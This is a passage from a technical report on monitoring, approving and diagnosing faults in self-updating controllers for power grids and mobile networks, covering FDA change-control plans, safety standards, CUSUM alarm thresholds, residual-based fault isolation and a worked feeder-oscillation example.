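| The gates reject dangerous versions | Until the pipeline or the plant changes | Deliberately faulty versions that the gates rejected | A dangerous version that passed |
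| The filter stops at least 99 in 100 dangerous actions | Until the filter or the plant changes | 300 successful test interventions | Measurements outside the filter's error bound |
| This version proposes a dangerous action less than once in 100 hours | One version | Replay, simulation and shadow mode | More filter interventions than the claim allows |
| Conditions are within this version's operating envelope | One version at one site | A comparison of site data with test data | New equipment, a new layout or unfamiliar traffic |

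Engineers can easily neglect to check that the approval gates catch faulty updates. If they plant 60 faulty versions and the gates reject them all, they can be 95 per cent confident that the gates miss fewer than one in 20 faults of those kinds. They learn much less about kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

The last column lists the measurements the operator should collect and what to stop relying on when one of them goes wrong. *Safe Learning in Unmanned and Autonomous Systems* (Tomlin, 2017) presents an assurance argument that combines evidence from design and operation. It also describes a small learning drone that rechecks part of its own assurance argument by measuring disturbances in flight and estimating whether its safety guarantee still holds. In one test, the drone's first model was wrong in part of its flying space, so the drone shrank the region it treated as safe until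 it had computed a better model. A grid operator could respond similarly by narrowing a controller's permitted range while engineers investigate.

For a controller that updates every minute, engineers have to argue in one safety case that every version the update rule can produce is acceptable, because they cannot write a separate case for each version. For a neural network, they would have to base that argument on the filter and on limits to how much and how often the network may change.

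### Approving a range of changes in advance

US regulators can formally approve a change to a medical device before the manufacturer makes it. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety. Since December 2022, US law has let it submit a predetermined change control plan with the device and then make the planned changes without asking again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, explains how this works for devices that use AI.

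In the 2024 text, a plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific, testable changes. The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will manage data and retrain, evaluate and release the model. The impact assessment covers the risks of each change, the effect of one change on another, and their cumulative effect. Plans can include changes that software makes automatically, which FDA also calls "continuous learning". FDA suggests that manufacturers set limits on these updates.

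Two of the rules would transfer well to a grid or mobile network. If a new version fails its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the version. Manufacturers should also compare each version with both the original device and the last modified one. If an operator accepted any version that performed at least 99 per cent as well as the one before, performance could fall by 18 per cent over 20 updates without any version failing that comparison. A comparison with the original would show the decline.

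A similar plan for a voltage controller might allow 12 named parameters to change within stated ranges, at most once a week, using data from one feeder. The filter, sensors and voltage limits would stay fixed. Any other change would go back to the approver. A device that departs from its FDA-approved plan is generally illegal to sell, and the agency can seek its seizure.

Approving each version separately lets a reviewer examine the model that will run, which is practical for monthly retraining, but it leaves an ageing model in control during the review. With advance approval, the reviewer never sees the later models, so safety depends on the tests in the plan, and any gap in them applies to every update. Frequent updates increase the risk that a faulty version will pass. If retraining produced a faulty version every day and each had a 1 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least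 one would pass within a year would be 97 per cent. A plan should therefore limit how often new versions may be submitted for testing, and engineers should replace the sealed test cases from time to time.

Experience with these plans is still limited. Of the 1,016 AI devices that FDA had authorised by the end of 2024, 15 had a plan (Carvalho et al., 2025). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, May 2026) reports research showing that most manufacturers still did not use them. An FDA official said in late 2024 that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive. The precedent up to then was therefore for planned retraining, although continuous learning was permitted in principle.

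FDA asks whether a change will be the same on every device or will adapt to each site, and on networks either choice raises a problem that most medical devices do not. On a grid, an identical change can introduce the same fault everywhere at once, while local changes produce many versions, each with little evidence behind it. A plan for the inverters on one feeder would need to limit their combined change as well as each inverter's own.

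### What the safety standards say

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has no general rule for controllers that learn in service. The closest entries are in a table of software design techniques, which lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" and dynamic reconfiguration as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards and makes no recommendation for or against them at SIL 1. Developers may still use a technique that is not recommended if they justify it. The standard also requires an impact analysis before any software modification, which suits monthly versions much better than continuous updates. Its committees were working on a new edition in 2025.

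According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4 even though it recognises that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that the standard's users still disagreed about what following its practices shows about the finished system. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in some cases, and that those who merely follow a standard in such cases may miss chances to reduce risk.

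ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers the use of AI in safety functions. It sorts AI technology by whether developers can meet existing safety standards as they are, can meet them with additional methods, or have no known way to meet them. As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements. In 2025, ISO and IEC were drafting a successor that would set requirements, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440.

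UL 4600 is better suited to a controller that changes. This US standard, first published in 2020 and in its third edition by 2023, covers autonomous products, mainly vehicles. It requires the developer to keep a safety case up to date after changes and to use measurements in service to test whether its claims still hold. A utility could use the same method, but UL 4600 contains nothing specific to voltage or radio control.

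Aviation regulators have been more restrictive. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models trained offline and frozen before approval, but not online learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing and needs continuing assurance in operation.

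Operators of power and telecoms networks have few alternatives to these documents. CISA says international AI standards are mostly written for office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards operational technology requires. For AI that updates control logic while running, CISA recommends safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state that give a person the chance to intervene.

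## How do operators notice unexpected behaviour?

An update can pass every test and still go wrong in service, sometimes weeks before anything visibly fails. Operators can look for early signs in the plant, the controller and the safety filter. Only one of the detection tools described below is in daily use at a power company, and it checks forecasts rather than a controller. The rest of the evidence comes mostly from recorded measurements, simulations and calculations.

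### What to monitor

| Signal | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits, such as voltage or line loading | Harm that has started or is close | A learner that is getting worse behind a working filter |
| Residuals | A plant or sensor that no longer matches the model | Very slow changes, and errors that affect model and measurement alike |
| Distribution of inputs | Conditions absent from training | A change in the right action when the inputs look the same |
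| Difference from the baseline controller's action | Unusual decisions | Mistakes that both controllers make from the same bad reading |
| Learned parameters and their rate of change | Drift, and faults that the controller is compensating for | Harmful behaviour from parameters that look ordinary |
| Safety filter interventions | Dangerous proposals | Dangerous actions that the filter's model wrongly allows |

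Limit alarms are the simplest way to notice unexpected behaviour, but they sound late and usually check each reading by itself. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes an alarm for large loads that change in step at several substations. The alarm tracks how the substations' power readings vary together, using data that grid operators already collect. On a real-time simulator, it could combine three readings that were each within limits into a single alarm, but it missed some of the shortest episodes.

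A good safety filter makes limit alarms less informative. While the filter works, the voltage will look normal even if the policy gets worse, but the number of interventions will rise. The assurance case described earlier allowed less than one dangerous proposal in 100 hours. Even at one per 100 hours, three or more interventions in a day would occur by chance only about once in 500 days, so operators would then have good reason to doubt that the controller still meets that requirement.

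Residuals can reveal a faulty sensor before the plant reaches a limit, but not always. *Power Interpretable Causal ODE Networks* (2026) warns that a sensor in a power system may drift too slowly to trigger an alarm but still degrade control over time. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) tested residuals on signals from a nuclear reactor. The method detected falsified data once the false power reading began to fall, but had difficulty detecting the attack at the start, when the false data still looked like normal operation.

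Checking the inputs can miss a change in how the network responds to control actions. If opening a switch triples a feeder's sensitivity to reactive power, sunshine and demand may look the same as yesterday, even though yesterday's action is now too strong. A network-wide check can also miss local problems. *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* (2026) points out that traffic can drift in particular cells while the overall distribution appears stable.

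An operator can run the baseline controller in the background on the same measurements and compare its actions with the learning controller's. Some difference is desirable, because a learning controller that always acted as the baseline does would be pointless. Operators should therefore check whether the two differ more or less than they did in the approval trials.

Learned parameters need limits on their values as well as on how fast they change. In the earlier example, where a gain rose until the loop failed, the gain rose about 200 times faster at the start than just before the failure. A rate alarm would have sounded while the change was harmless and then stopped. An alarm set to sound when the gain passed 10 would have done so after 16 minutes, which was 46 minutes before the loop became unstable.

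### The CUSUM test

An alarm that looks at one reading at a time has to ignore small deviations, or noise would set it off constantly. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds small deviations together until they amount to good evidence of a change:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) is above h.

Here z(t) is the latest deviation from normal, measured in standard deviations. The test subtracts an allowance, k, at every sample, and h is the alarm threshold. S cannot fall below zero, so a long quiet period does not build up a negative total that would delay a later alarm. A second sum, which uses −z(t), detects shifts in the other direction.

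The standard setting is k = 0.5 and h = 5. In normal operation z averages zero, so S tends to lose 0.5 per sample and stays near zero. If the average shifts up by one standard deviation, S gains 0.5 per sample instead and reaches 5 after about 10 samples.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, compares this two-sided test with a simple alarm that sounds when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from normal.

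| Shift, in standard deviations | Average samples to a CUSUM alarm | Average samples to a simple alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10 | 44 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

CUSUM detects small shifts much sooner and gives fewer false alarms, but the simple alarm is slightly faster for large shifts, so engineers often run both. They set CUSUM's k to half the size of the shift they want to detect. According to the lecture notes *Statistical Process Control* (2026), with this k, no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects that shift sooner on average.

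### False alarms across a whole network

One false alarm in 465 samples is hard to tolerate when an operator applies the test across a network. With 1,000 controllers each supplying one sample a second, the test would produce about two false alarms a second, or 186,000 a day. The North American grid has more than 2,500 phasor measurement units, sensors that each take 30 to 60 samples a second, according to *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (El Mrabet and Ranganathan, 2026). Testing just one signal from each unit would produce 160 to 320 false alarms a second.

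A higher threshold helps a great deal. The figures below use a standard approximation for the 1,000 controllers, with k still at 0.5.

| Threshold h | Delay for a shift of 1 standard deviation | Delay for a shift of 0.25 | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 seconds | 2.3 minutes | 186,000 |
| 10 | 20 seconds | 35 minutes | 1,220 |
| 15 | 30 seconds | 7 hours | 8 |

Tripling the threshold delays the alarm for a moderate shift by only 20 seconds, but a small shift can then go unnoticed for most of a working day, which matters if the controller accumulates its errors. A separate, slower test can cover the small shifts. It averages each 16 seconds of readings before testing them, which cuts the noise to a quarter, so a shift of 0.25 standard deviations becomes a shift of one standard deviation. With its threshold h at 15, the slower test detects this shift in about eight minutes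 and adds one false alarm every two days across all 1,000 controllers.

These figures assume that the noise follows a bell curve and that each reading is independent of the last. Feeder readings often aren't independent, because a cloud can push the voltage the same way for several minutes, and the test counts each second's reading as new evidence. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), a study of how to find hidden computing loads from their electricity use, found that false positives on real meters were 100 to 1,000 times more common than its textbook model predicted. If the same were true here, the eight false alarms a day would become 800 to 8,000. Engineers should therefore set thresholds from long recordings of the site itself.

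Operators also need to check that the alarm works. *AdaptLSTM* (2026), which forecasts the workload of cloud computers, lists several settings that stopped its drift detector from raising alarms. One version required the forecast error to rise by 30 per cent, which it rarely did even when conditions were drifting. An operator would have seen no alarms and could have concluded that nothing was wrong. Replaying recordings with artificial drift added would expose this kind of mistake before the detector goes into service.

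### How adaptation hides a fault

A feedback controller corrects the effects of a fault along with every other disturbance. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013), which tested fault detectors on a model helicopter's dynamics, notes that this correction makes faults harder to detect.

Suppose an inverter has to absorb 0.3 units of reactive power to hold a feeder's voltage at its target, and it accepts commands of up to 0.6. As the inverter ages, it delivers only 80 per cent of what the controller requests, so the controller raises its request to 0.375 and the voltage stays the same. When the inverter delivers only half, the request reaches 0.6 and the voltage is still on target. The request can go no higher, so any further decline in the inverter lets the voltage rise. To operators who chart only the voltage, the inverter would seem to fail suddenly,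 although the controller's requests had shown the decline from the beginning.

An adaptive controller makes a weakening inverter harder to notice than a fixed controller does. With a fixed gain, the feeder would respond more slowly as the inverter weakened, and an engineer might notice. An adaptive controller raises its gain to compensate, so even the speed of response looks normal. The X-15's adaptive controller hid failed components from its pilots in the same way.

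Engineers often want adaptation to compensate for faults. *Fault tolerant controller design for a class of affine nonlinear systems* (2020) describes a "fault-hiding" approach, in which an adaptive layer makes up for a damaged actuator and leaves the original controller unchanged. *A Data-driven Adaptive Controller Reconfiguration for Fault Mitigation* (2019) presents a method that keeps a simulated mechanical system stable after one of its springs starts to soften. Keeping the plant running is usually right, but the operator still needs to know that the system has lost its spare capacity.

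Learned parameters can help operators notice unexpected behaviour if engineers choose ones with a physical meaning. *Adaptive Controller For Simultaneous Spacecraft Attitude Tracking And Reaction Wheel Fault Detection* (2025) simulates a spacecraft that turns by changing the speed of spinning wheels. The controller compensates for a weak wheel and estimates the health of each one. In two of the test cases the estimates settled close to the true values, but in another they were less accurate for the healthy wheels, partly because of disturbances that the design had left out. A utility could ask for a similar estimate of each inverter's strength. The weights of a large neural network can't be interpreted this way, so operators have to rely on the commands the controller sends.

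### When the detector also learns

Many detectors keep updating their baseline so that seasonal changes don't raise alarms, but the baseline can then absorb a slow fault. Suppose a CUSUM test compares each day's average reading with a moving average that has a time constant of seven days, and a sensor starts to drift by 0.05 standard deviations a day. The moving average follows the drift and stays only 0.35 standard deviations behind. This is less than the test's allowance of 0.5, so the sum doesn't build steadily towards an alarm. After 100 days the sensor is wrong by five standard deviations. The same test against a fixed reference would typically have raised an alarm in under four weeks.

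The alarm for a sudden fault is also temporary. If a fault sets off this detector and nobody responds for three weeks, the moving average absorbs 95 per cent of the change and the alarm clears, even though nobody has repaired the fault.

The risk is greater when an alarm triggers more learning. *Multi-grained spatial-temporal feature complementarity for accurate online cellular traffic prediction* (2025) describes a traffic model that makes small updates in normal conditions and switches to an "aggressive update" when it detects drift. Switching is sensible if phone users have changed their habits, but if a counter in the base station has failed, the model will learn the false counts faster. *DRST* (2025), a tool for monitoring software-based networks, also uses drift in unlabelled live data to trigger model updates.

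False alarms also directly harm these systems. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) tested online-learning models that reset after each drift alarm, and in nearly all cases, many false alarms made the models less accurate. An attacker could also exploit a learning detector. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) reports several studies in which false data fooled AI systems meant to protect the grid.

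A frozen reference that only a named person can reset is the obvious protection. It will trigger more alarms as the network legitimately changes, so it works best alongside an adaptive detector. If the frozen reference triggers an alarm and the adaptive detector does not, the change was probably gradual, and someone should find the cause before accepting it as normal.

### Recent tests on grid and wireless data

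The French power company EDF uses a detector called TAMIS to check its day-ahead production forecasts. In *From Benchmarks to Production*, Vautier, Caron and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 6,931 days of expert-labelled data, 376 of them abnormal. They scored detectors from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding abnormal days without flagging normal ones. On the main dataset, where random guessing would score about 0.05, the best standard detector scored 0.23 on the raw data and TAMIS scored 0.84. Most of the improvement came from describing each day with well-chosen features, since a standard detector given the same features scored 0.68.

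TAMIS scored only 0.56 on a set of thermal plant data, based on just 12 abnormal days. For each day tested, its final stage had also trained on all the other labelled days, including later ones that would not be available in service. When Vautier and colleagues trained it on the main dataset alone and applied it to the thermal plants, its score fell by about a third. They report that unfamiliar conditions cause most of its false alarms in use.

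*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) is the closest test for a learned controller. Several neural networks estimate the outcome of each action on a simulated 907-bus low-voltage feeder, and strong disagreement among them suggests that conditions are unfamiliar. The unfamiliar cases included noisy sensors, falsified data, load surges and household demand recorded in London. With the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of these cases, the best version also flagged 5.8 per cent of ordinary days. A much simpler test of how unusual the inputs were flagged 5.9 per cent, so the extra networks hardly improved detection.

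The disagreement score was much better than the simpler tests at identifying which unfamiliar days were harmful. On a scale where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated, it reached 0.61 for lost performance and 0.46 for broken limits. The simpler tests scored below zero for performance and at most 0.11 for limits. Unfamiliar conditions are often harmless, so a utility with limited staff would gain more from this ranking than from another small improvement in detection.

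The false-alarm rate would still be a problem on a large network. Suppose 1,000 feeders each have a 1 per cent chance of unusual conditions on a given day. The detector would raise about 67 alarms a day, 57 of them false. CISA advises operators to compare false positives with the base rate of real events in this way. Zhang also let the detector switch the simulated feeder to a conventional optimiser. With a threshold meant to miss 10 per cent of seriously degraded states, the optimiser took over in 76 per cent of test episodes and removed 94 per cent of the excess limit violations in critical states. Unusual days are probably rarer on a real feeder, but a learned controller that hands over three days in four would be hard to justify.

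In the telecoms study *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025), Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues used Bluetooth signal strengths measured on an outdoor testbed. They divided the recordings into 30 batches and added signals from new locations to 10 of them.

| Detector | Drifted batches found, of 10 | False alarms, in 20 normal batches |
|---|---|---|
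| TabAutoDrift (new) | 9 | 0 |
| CFPT (new) | 8 | 0 |
| DDM | 7 | 3 |
| CUSUM | 7 | 5 |
| ADWIN | 6 | 4 |

The two new methods retrain a small model on each batch and measure how differently it learns, so they need no correct answers from the live network. The results are promising, but the drift was artificial and the older detectors used published default settings that were not tuned to the data. There were no false alarms in 20 batches, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

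A drift detector's performance depends heavily on the type of drift. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), a detector called ABCD(X) scored up to 0.98 out of 1 when the experimenters shuffled the input features and zero when they swapped the labels. Performance also depends on the amount of data. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five detectors for 30 simulated days on census data that contained no drift. A popular measure called the population stability index raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 samples a day, on 1.6 days on average with 200, and on none with 300. Singh also says that a stricter threshold greatly reduced false alarms for three other detectors, but the paper's detailed tables give the same counts with and without it.

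### The people who read the alarms

EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, considers an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes very likely to be acceptable for one operator in its widely used guideline. That is fewer than 144 alarms a day for everything the operator supervises, so learning controllers can account for only some of them. In 1994, two operators at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion, according to the UK's Health and Safety Executive. No one can assess an alarm every two or three seconds, so operators miss important ones.

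*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that frequent false alarms can also train operators to disregard alerts. In the feeder example, an operator who dismissed all 67 daily alarms would be right about six times out of seven.

EDF ranks the anomalies and emails experts only the worst, once a day. Before TAMIS, the main difficulty was the volume of alarms, and the experts say they can now sort through them more efficiently. Vautier and colleagues do not give the number of alarms before and after, so the size of the improvement is unknown. On a day with many faults, the short list may leave some out. A daily email suits a forecast for the next day but is far too slow for a controller that acts every second. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators are aware of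 them.

Operators may also assume that nothing is wrong because no alarm has sounded. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working as the company's transmission lines began to fail. The resulting blackout cut power to about 50 million people. The US–Canada task force that investigated it found that for over an hour nobody in the control room realised their computer systems were not working properly. The software was conventional, but an operator who relies on a learned detector faces the same risk. A regular test alarm sent all the way from the sensor to the operator's screen would reveal this kind of failure.

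CISA also expects heavy reliance on AI to erode the manual skills that staff need when the AI fails. This is expert judgement, and there is little direct evidence from control rooms because so few of them supervise learning controllers. Staff will certainly have fewer chances to practise. If a controller hands over to people once every two years and five crews share the shifts, each crew will face a real handover about once a decade. CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as separate voltage readings or their own senses, and to know what to do when the outputs are wrong. Operators could combine this training with scheduled periods of manual control, which would also show whether the crew can still run the network without the controller.

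## How do they find out what kind of problem it is?

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not what. A loose wire, a new network layout, last night's update or an intruder could each make a voltage swing up and down, and the remedy for one can be useless or harmful for another. Only one incident described below happened in live operation, and it involved a conventional controller at a power station. The mobile-network evidence comes from a testbed, and the rest comes from simulations, test cases and worked examples.

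### Seven causes and the first action for each

| Cause | Example | First action | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed sensor or actuator | A loose connection makes the voltage read low | Stop the controller from using that device | Restoring an earlier version, which reads the same sensor |
| Changed plant | Switching makes the voltage more sensitive to reactive power | Limit how strongly the controller may act | Retraining on data from the old layout |
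| Unusual but valid conditions | An eclipse cuts solar output at midday | Leave the controller running while limits hold, and watch it | Deleting the readings as errors |
| Software or data-pipeline defect | A program swaps two columns of measurements | Stop updates and repair the pipeline | Retraining on the swapped data |
| Learning error | The model has reversed cause and effect | Stop learning and restore an earlier version | Replacing healthy equipment |
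| Wrong objective | The controller saves power by cutting off distant phones | Take it out of service until someone rewrites the objective | Restoring a version with the same objective |
| Hostile interference | An intruder falsifies meter readings | Block the intruder and save the evidence, while keeping the power on | Restarting computers, which erases evidence in memory |

The most important distinction is between an attack and an accident, because it determines who has to respond. According to *Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in IoT-Enabled Smart Grids Using Machine Learning* (2026), a natural disturbance usually needs an electrical or operational response, while an attack needs a cybersecurity response as well. Operators who mistake an attack for a fault may repair the damage and leave the intruder inside. The opposite mistake wastes time, as when engineers at Cloudflare, which carries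 traffic for many websites, at first mistook their own software failure for an attack.

One fault can also cause another, as when a controller trains on a faulty sensor's readings, so finding one doesn't rule out others.

### Random and systematic faults

Safety standards also divide failures into random and systematic ones. A random failure occurs at an unpredictable time because a component, such as a capacitor, has degraded. A systematic failure follows from a definite cause, and engineers can remove it only by changing something such as the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures.

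The distinction affects both repair and redundancy. Replacing a worn-out sensor with a new one of the same type fixes the problem, but a new computer running the same faulty software fails in the same way. If two sensors each fail independently once in 1,000 demands, they will fail together about once in a million demands. But if a program fails once in 1,000 demands, two copies of it will still fail together once in 1,000 demands.

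Engineers disagree about whether errors in learned models are only systematic or also random. IEC 61508 generally treats software faults as systematic. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) puts biased datasets and fragile models in that category, but notes that the standard is not explicit about machine learning. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues that all machine-learning models are stochastic and therefore have random errors too. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes giving AI software part of a safety system's allowance for random failures.

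Engineers diagnosing a learned error are safer treating it as systematic, because a frozen network normally gives the same output for the same input. Its errors look random because the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably. Engineers can reasonably estimate how often these errors occur, but they should not multiply the failure rates of two copies as if the copies were independent.

A learning controller can suffer random hardware faults, such as a memory error that alters one of its weights. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) classes a similar example, a neuron that randomly changes its connections, as a conventional fault. It counts only faults in the training set, the learning algorithm or the network's structure as machine-learning faults. Failures from machine-learning faults look like those of any other software because the controller gives a wrong output, so operators can't identify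 a learning error from the bad action alone.

Runtime updates make it harder to identify the kind of problem because they can remove a systematic fault before anyone has studied it. Suppose a controller mishandles low demand on Sunday, and an update on Monday corrects the error. On Tuesday an engineer tests the updated controller, finds nothing wrong and blames a temporary hardware fault. The engineer needed to test Sunday's version to find the error, which may return after another update.

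The standards offer little help here. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) points out that ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes AI as a model that an algorithm consults, for example to make a prediction, whereas an adaptive controller sends commands to actuators. Ladkin concludes that electrotechnical standards have not adequately addressed the safety of adaptive controllers.

### Residuals that respond to different faults

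A single residual can show that something is wrong. To identify the fault, engineers design several residuals that each respond to some faults but not to others. *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (2020) gives the rule that engineers can isolate fault A from fault B if some residual responds to A but not to B.

For a feeder with one inverter and a separate voltage meter, three residuals might respond as follows.

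| Residual | Faulty controller sensor | Faulty meter | Weak inverter | Changed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's voltage reading minus the meter's | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Inverter's measured output minus its command | No | No | Yes | No |
| Meter's reading minus the voltage a network model predicts from the inverter's output | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Each column is the signature of a fault. *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) explains that a signature identifies a fault only if it differs from all the others. All four differ here. Without the last residual, a faulty sensor and a faulty meter would have the same signature, and the changed network would have no signature.

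Before anything fails, engineers can check which faults they would be able to tell apart. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) does this for a model of three connected water tanks with six possible faults. Its isolability matrix shows, for each true fault, which other faults would remain possible explanations. A utility could use such a matrix to decide where another meter would help most.

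None of the three residuals responds to a bad update, because the sensors, the inverter and the network are all behaving as expected. Finding a bad update requires testing the controller itself.

### Replaying the same inputs

Engineers can feed the recorded inputs to several versions of the controller:

1. They run the current version and check that it reproduces the recorded actions. If it doesn't, the cause may be a software defect, tampering or an incomplete record.
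2. They run the previous version. A difference shows that the update changed the controller's response, though not which response is better.
3. They run the baseline controller. If both learned versions agree with each other but not with the baseline, the error may be older than the update, or the learned response may be a genuine improvement.
4. If all three agree, engineers should look next at the inputs and the plant.

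Agreement between two learned versions is weak evidence that either is right. ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces, recommends comparing versions where engineers lack a reliable source of correct answers. It also recommends carefully assessing how independent the versions are, since versions built from the same training data may share gaps. The baseline controller is a better check because it was not trained on that data.

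Replay leaves out the plant's response, so engineers investigating an oscillation also have to run each version of the controller in a simulator, with the network as it was before the oscillation started and as it is now.

### Comparing sites with and without the update

Suppose dropped calls rise from 1.0 to 1.6 per cent at cells that received an update, and from 1.0 to 1.4 per cent at cells that did not. The difference suggests that the update caused 0.2 percentage points of the increase at the updated cells and something else caused the other 0.4.

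This works only if both groups faced the same conditions. In *RANalyzer*, Shirkhani, Prasad and colleagues (2026) explain that this assumption fails in mobile networks because the radio environment varies by place and time. They ran more than 8,600 automated tests of 69 releases of an open-source base station on an indoor testbed. Identical software could give different results, and in some periods data speeds stayed low despite a strong signal.

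Their alternative is to model the performance that the radio conditions and traffic load should produce, then treat any difference from the measured performance as a possible effect of the software. This needs no comparison group, but it requires measurements of everything else that affects performance, because the effect of anything missing from the model would be mistaken for an effect of the software. The study also did not test models that retrain themselves, since programmers had written the changes in the releases.

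Updated cells can also affect the comparison group. If they send too many phones to neighbouring cells in that group, those cells perform worse and the update looks less harmful than it is. If every controller learns from its own site, there are no sites without updates to compare against. An operator could keep a few controllers frozen for comparison, preferably away from those still updating.

### Checking against an independent source

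On 11 January 2019, the output of a steam turbine in Florida began to swing by about 200 megawatts every four seconds. NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019) traces this to a bad connection in a voltage transformer, which scales down a high voltage so that instruments can measure it. According to NERC's *Oscillation Analysis Webinar* (2019), the turbine controls read the generator's output as two thirds of its true value, so they reacted as if the turbine was receiving far too much steam and closed valves to stop it from spinning too fast. The output dropped, the apparent imbalance vanished, the valves reopened and the cycle began again.

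The plant's control system had three power signals and required two of them to match. All three came from the same voltage transformer, so they showed the same wrong value. The protection relays used different transformers and detected nothing unusual. Comparing the relays' voltage with the controller's would probably have revealed the fault, but the alarms led the operators to look in several places, and they could not see the alarm that identified the control function responsible. Brief spikes had appeared every few weeks since the previous August, too rarely for anyone to consider them serious.

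An independent reading can show that a measurement is wrong without showing whether someone falsified it. In *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis*, Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace a value through three records: the field measurement, the network packet and the application's log. If all three show the same abnormal value, they look for an equipment fault. If the packet differs from the field measurement, they suspect that an attacker changed the value in transit. If the value arrives intact and then changes unexpectedly inside the program, they suspect an attack on the computer's memory.

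They tested the method on five cases. In the last, an attacker altered a packet by about 4 per cent during a real equipment fault, and the method reported only the attack. Human analysts still have to choose which data path to examine and draw the conclusion. Attackers can also avoid leaving inconsistent records. Berkeley Lab lists specially crafted inputs as a way to sabotage learned controllers. If an attacker creates those inputs by changing real conditions, for example by switching large loads on and off, all three records will agree.

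### A feeder that starts to oscillate

Suppose a voltage controller refits itself at 2 a.m. At 2:10 p.m. a crew transfers its feeder to another substation, and within a minute the voltage starts to swing more and more widely. The obvious explanation is the transfer.

At each step, the controller sets the inverter's reactive power in proportion to the voltage deviation. The voltage swings die away if the correction is smaller than the deviation that prompted it, and grow if the correction is larger. For feeders with many inverters, *Learning Provably Stable Local Volt/Var Controllers for Efficient Network Operation* (2022) gives a similar condition for stability, that the network's sensitivity multiplied by the steepest slope of the control curves must be less than 1.

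The previous version used 0.12 units of reactive power for each 1 per cent of deviation, and the current one uses 0.16. The transfer raised the effect of each unit on the voltage from 0.05 to 0.07. The table shows the correction that each 1 per cent of deviation produces.

| Version | Before the transfer | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Previous | 0.60% | 0.84% |
| Current | 0.80% | 1.12% |

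The system is unstable only when the new version runs on the new layout. For 12 hours, the update had looked like an improvement, because it left 56 per cent of any steady disturbance uncorrected, down from 63 per cent. *Reverse and Forward Engineering of Local Voltage Control in Distribution Networks* (2018) describes this trade-off, in which a steeper response holds the voltage closer to its target but stability requires a gentler one.

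Engineers can measure the network's sensitivity from the oscillation itself. If the reactive power swings by 0.2 units and the voltage then swings by 0.014, the sensitivity is 0.07. They can combine this measurement with the other tests.

| Cause | Controller's sensor and the meter | Measured sensitivity | Previous version, given the same inputs | Other feeders with the same update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
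| Sensor fault | Disagree | 0.05 | Acts the same | Steady |
| Changed network | Agree | Well above 0.05 | Acts the same | Steady |
| Bad update | Agree | 0.05 | Acts more gently | Also oscillating |
| Update and network together | Agree | 0.07 | Acts more gently | Steady |

The timing also helps identify the cause. An update that was unstable on the old layout would have caused trouble soon after 2 a.m. An update could still be the cause if the controller updated again after the transfer, perhaps because a drift alarm triggered retraining. Switching also doesn't always disrupt a learned controller. In simulations from *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch* (2026), battery-control policies lost only a modest amount of performance on reconfigured networks.

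Some combinations of results would remain ambiguous:

- **The sensor and meter disagree, and the sensitivity appears to have changed.** The sensor may have failed just as the network changed, or the meter may be wrong, since engineers used it in both tests. Customers' smart meters could settle the question.
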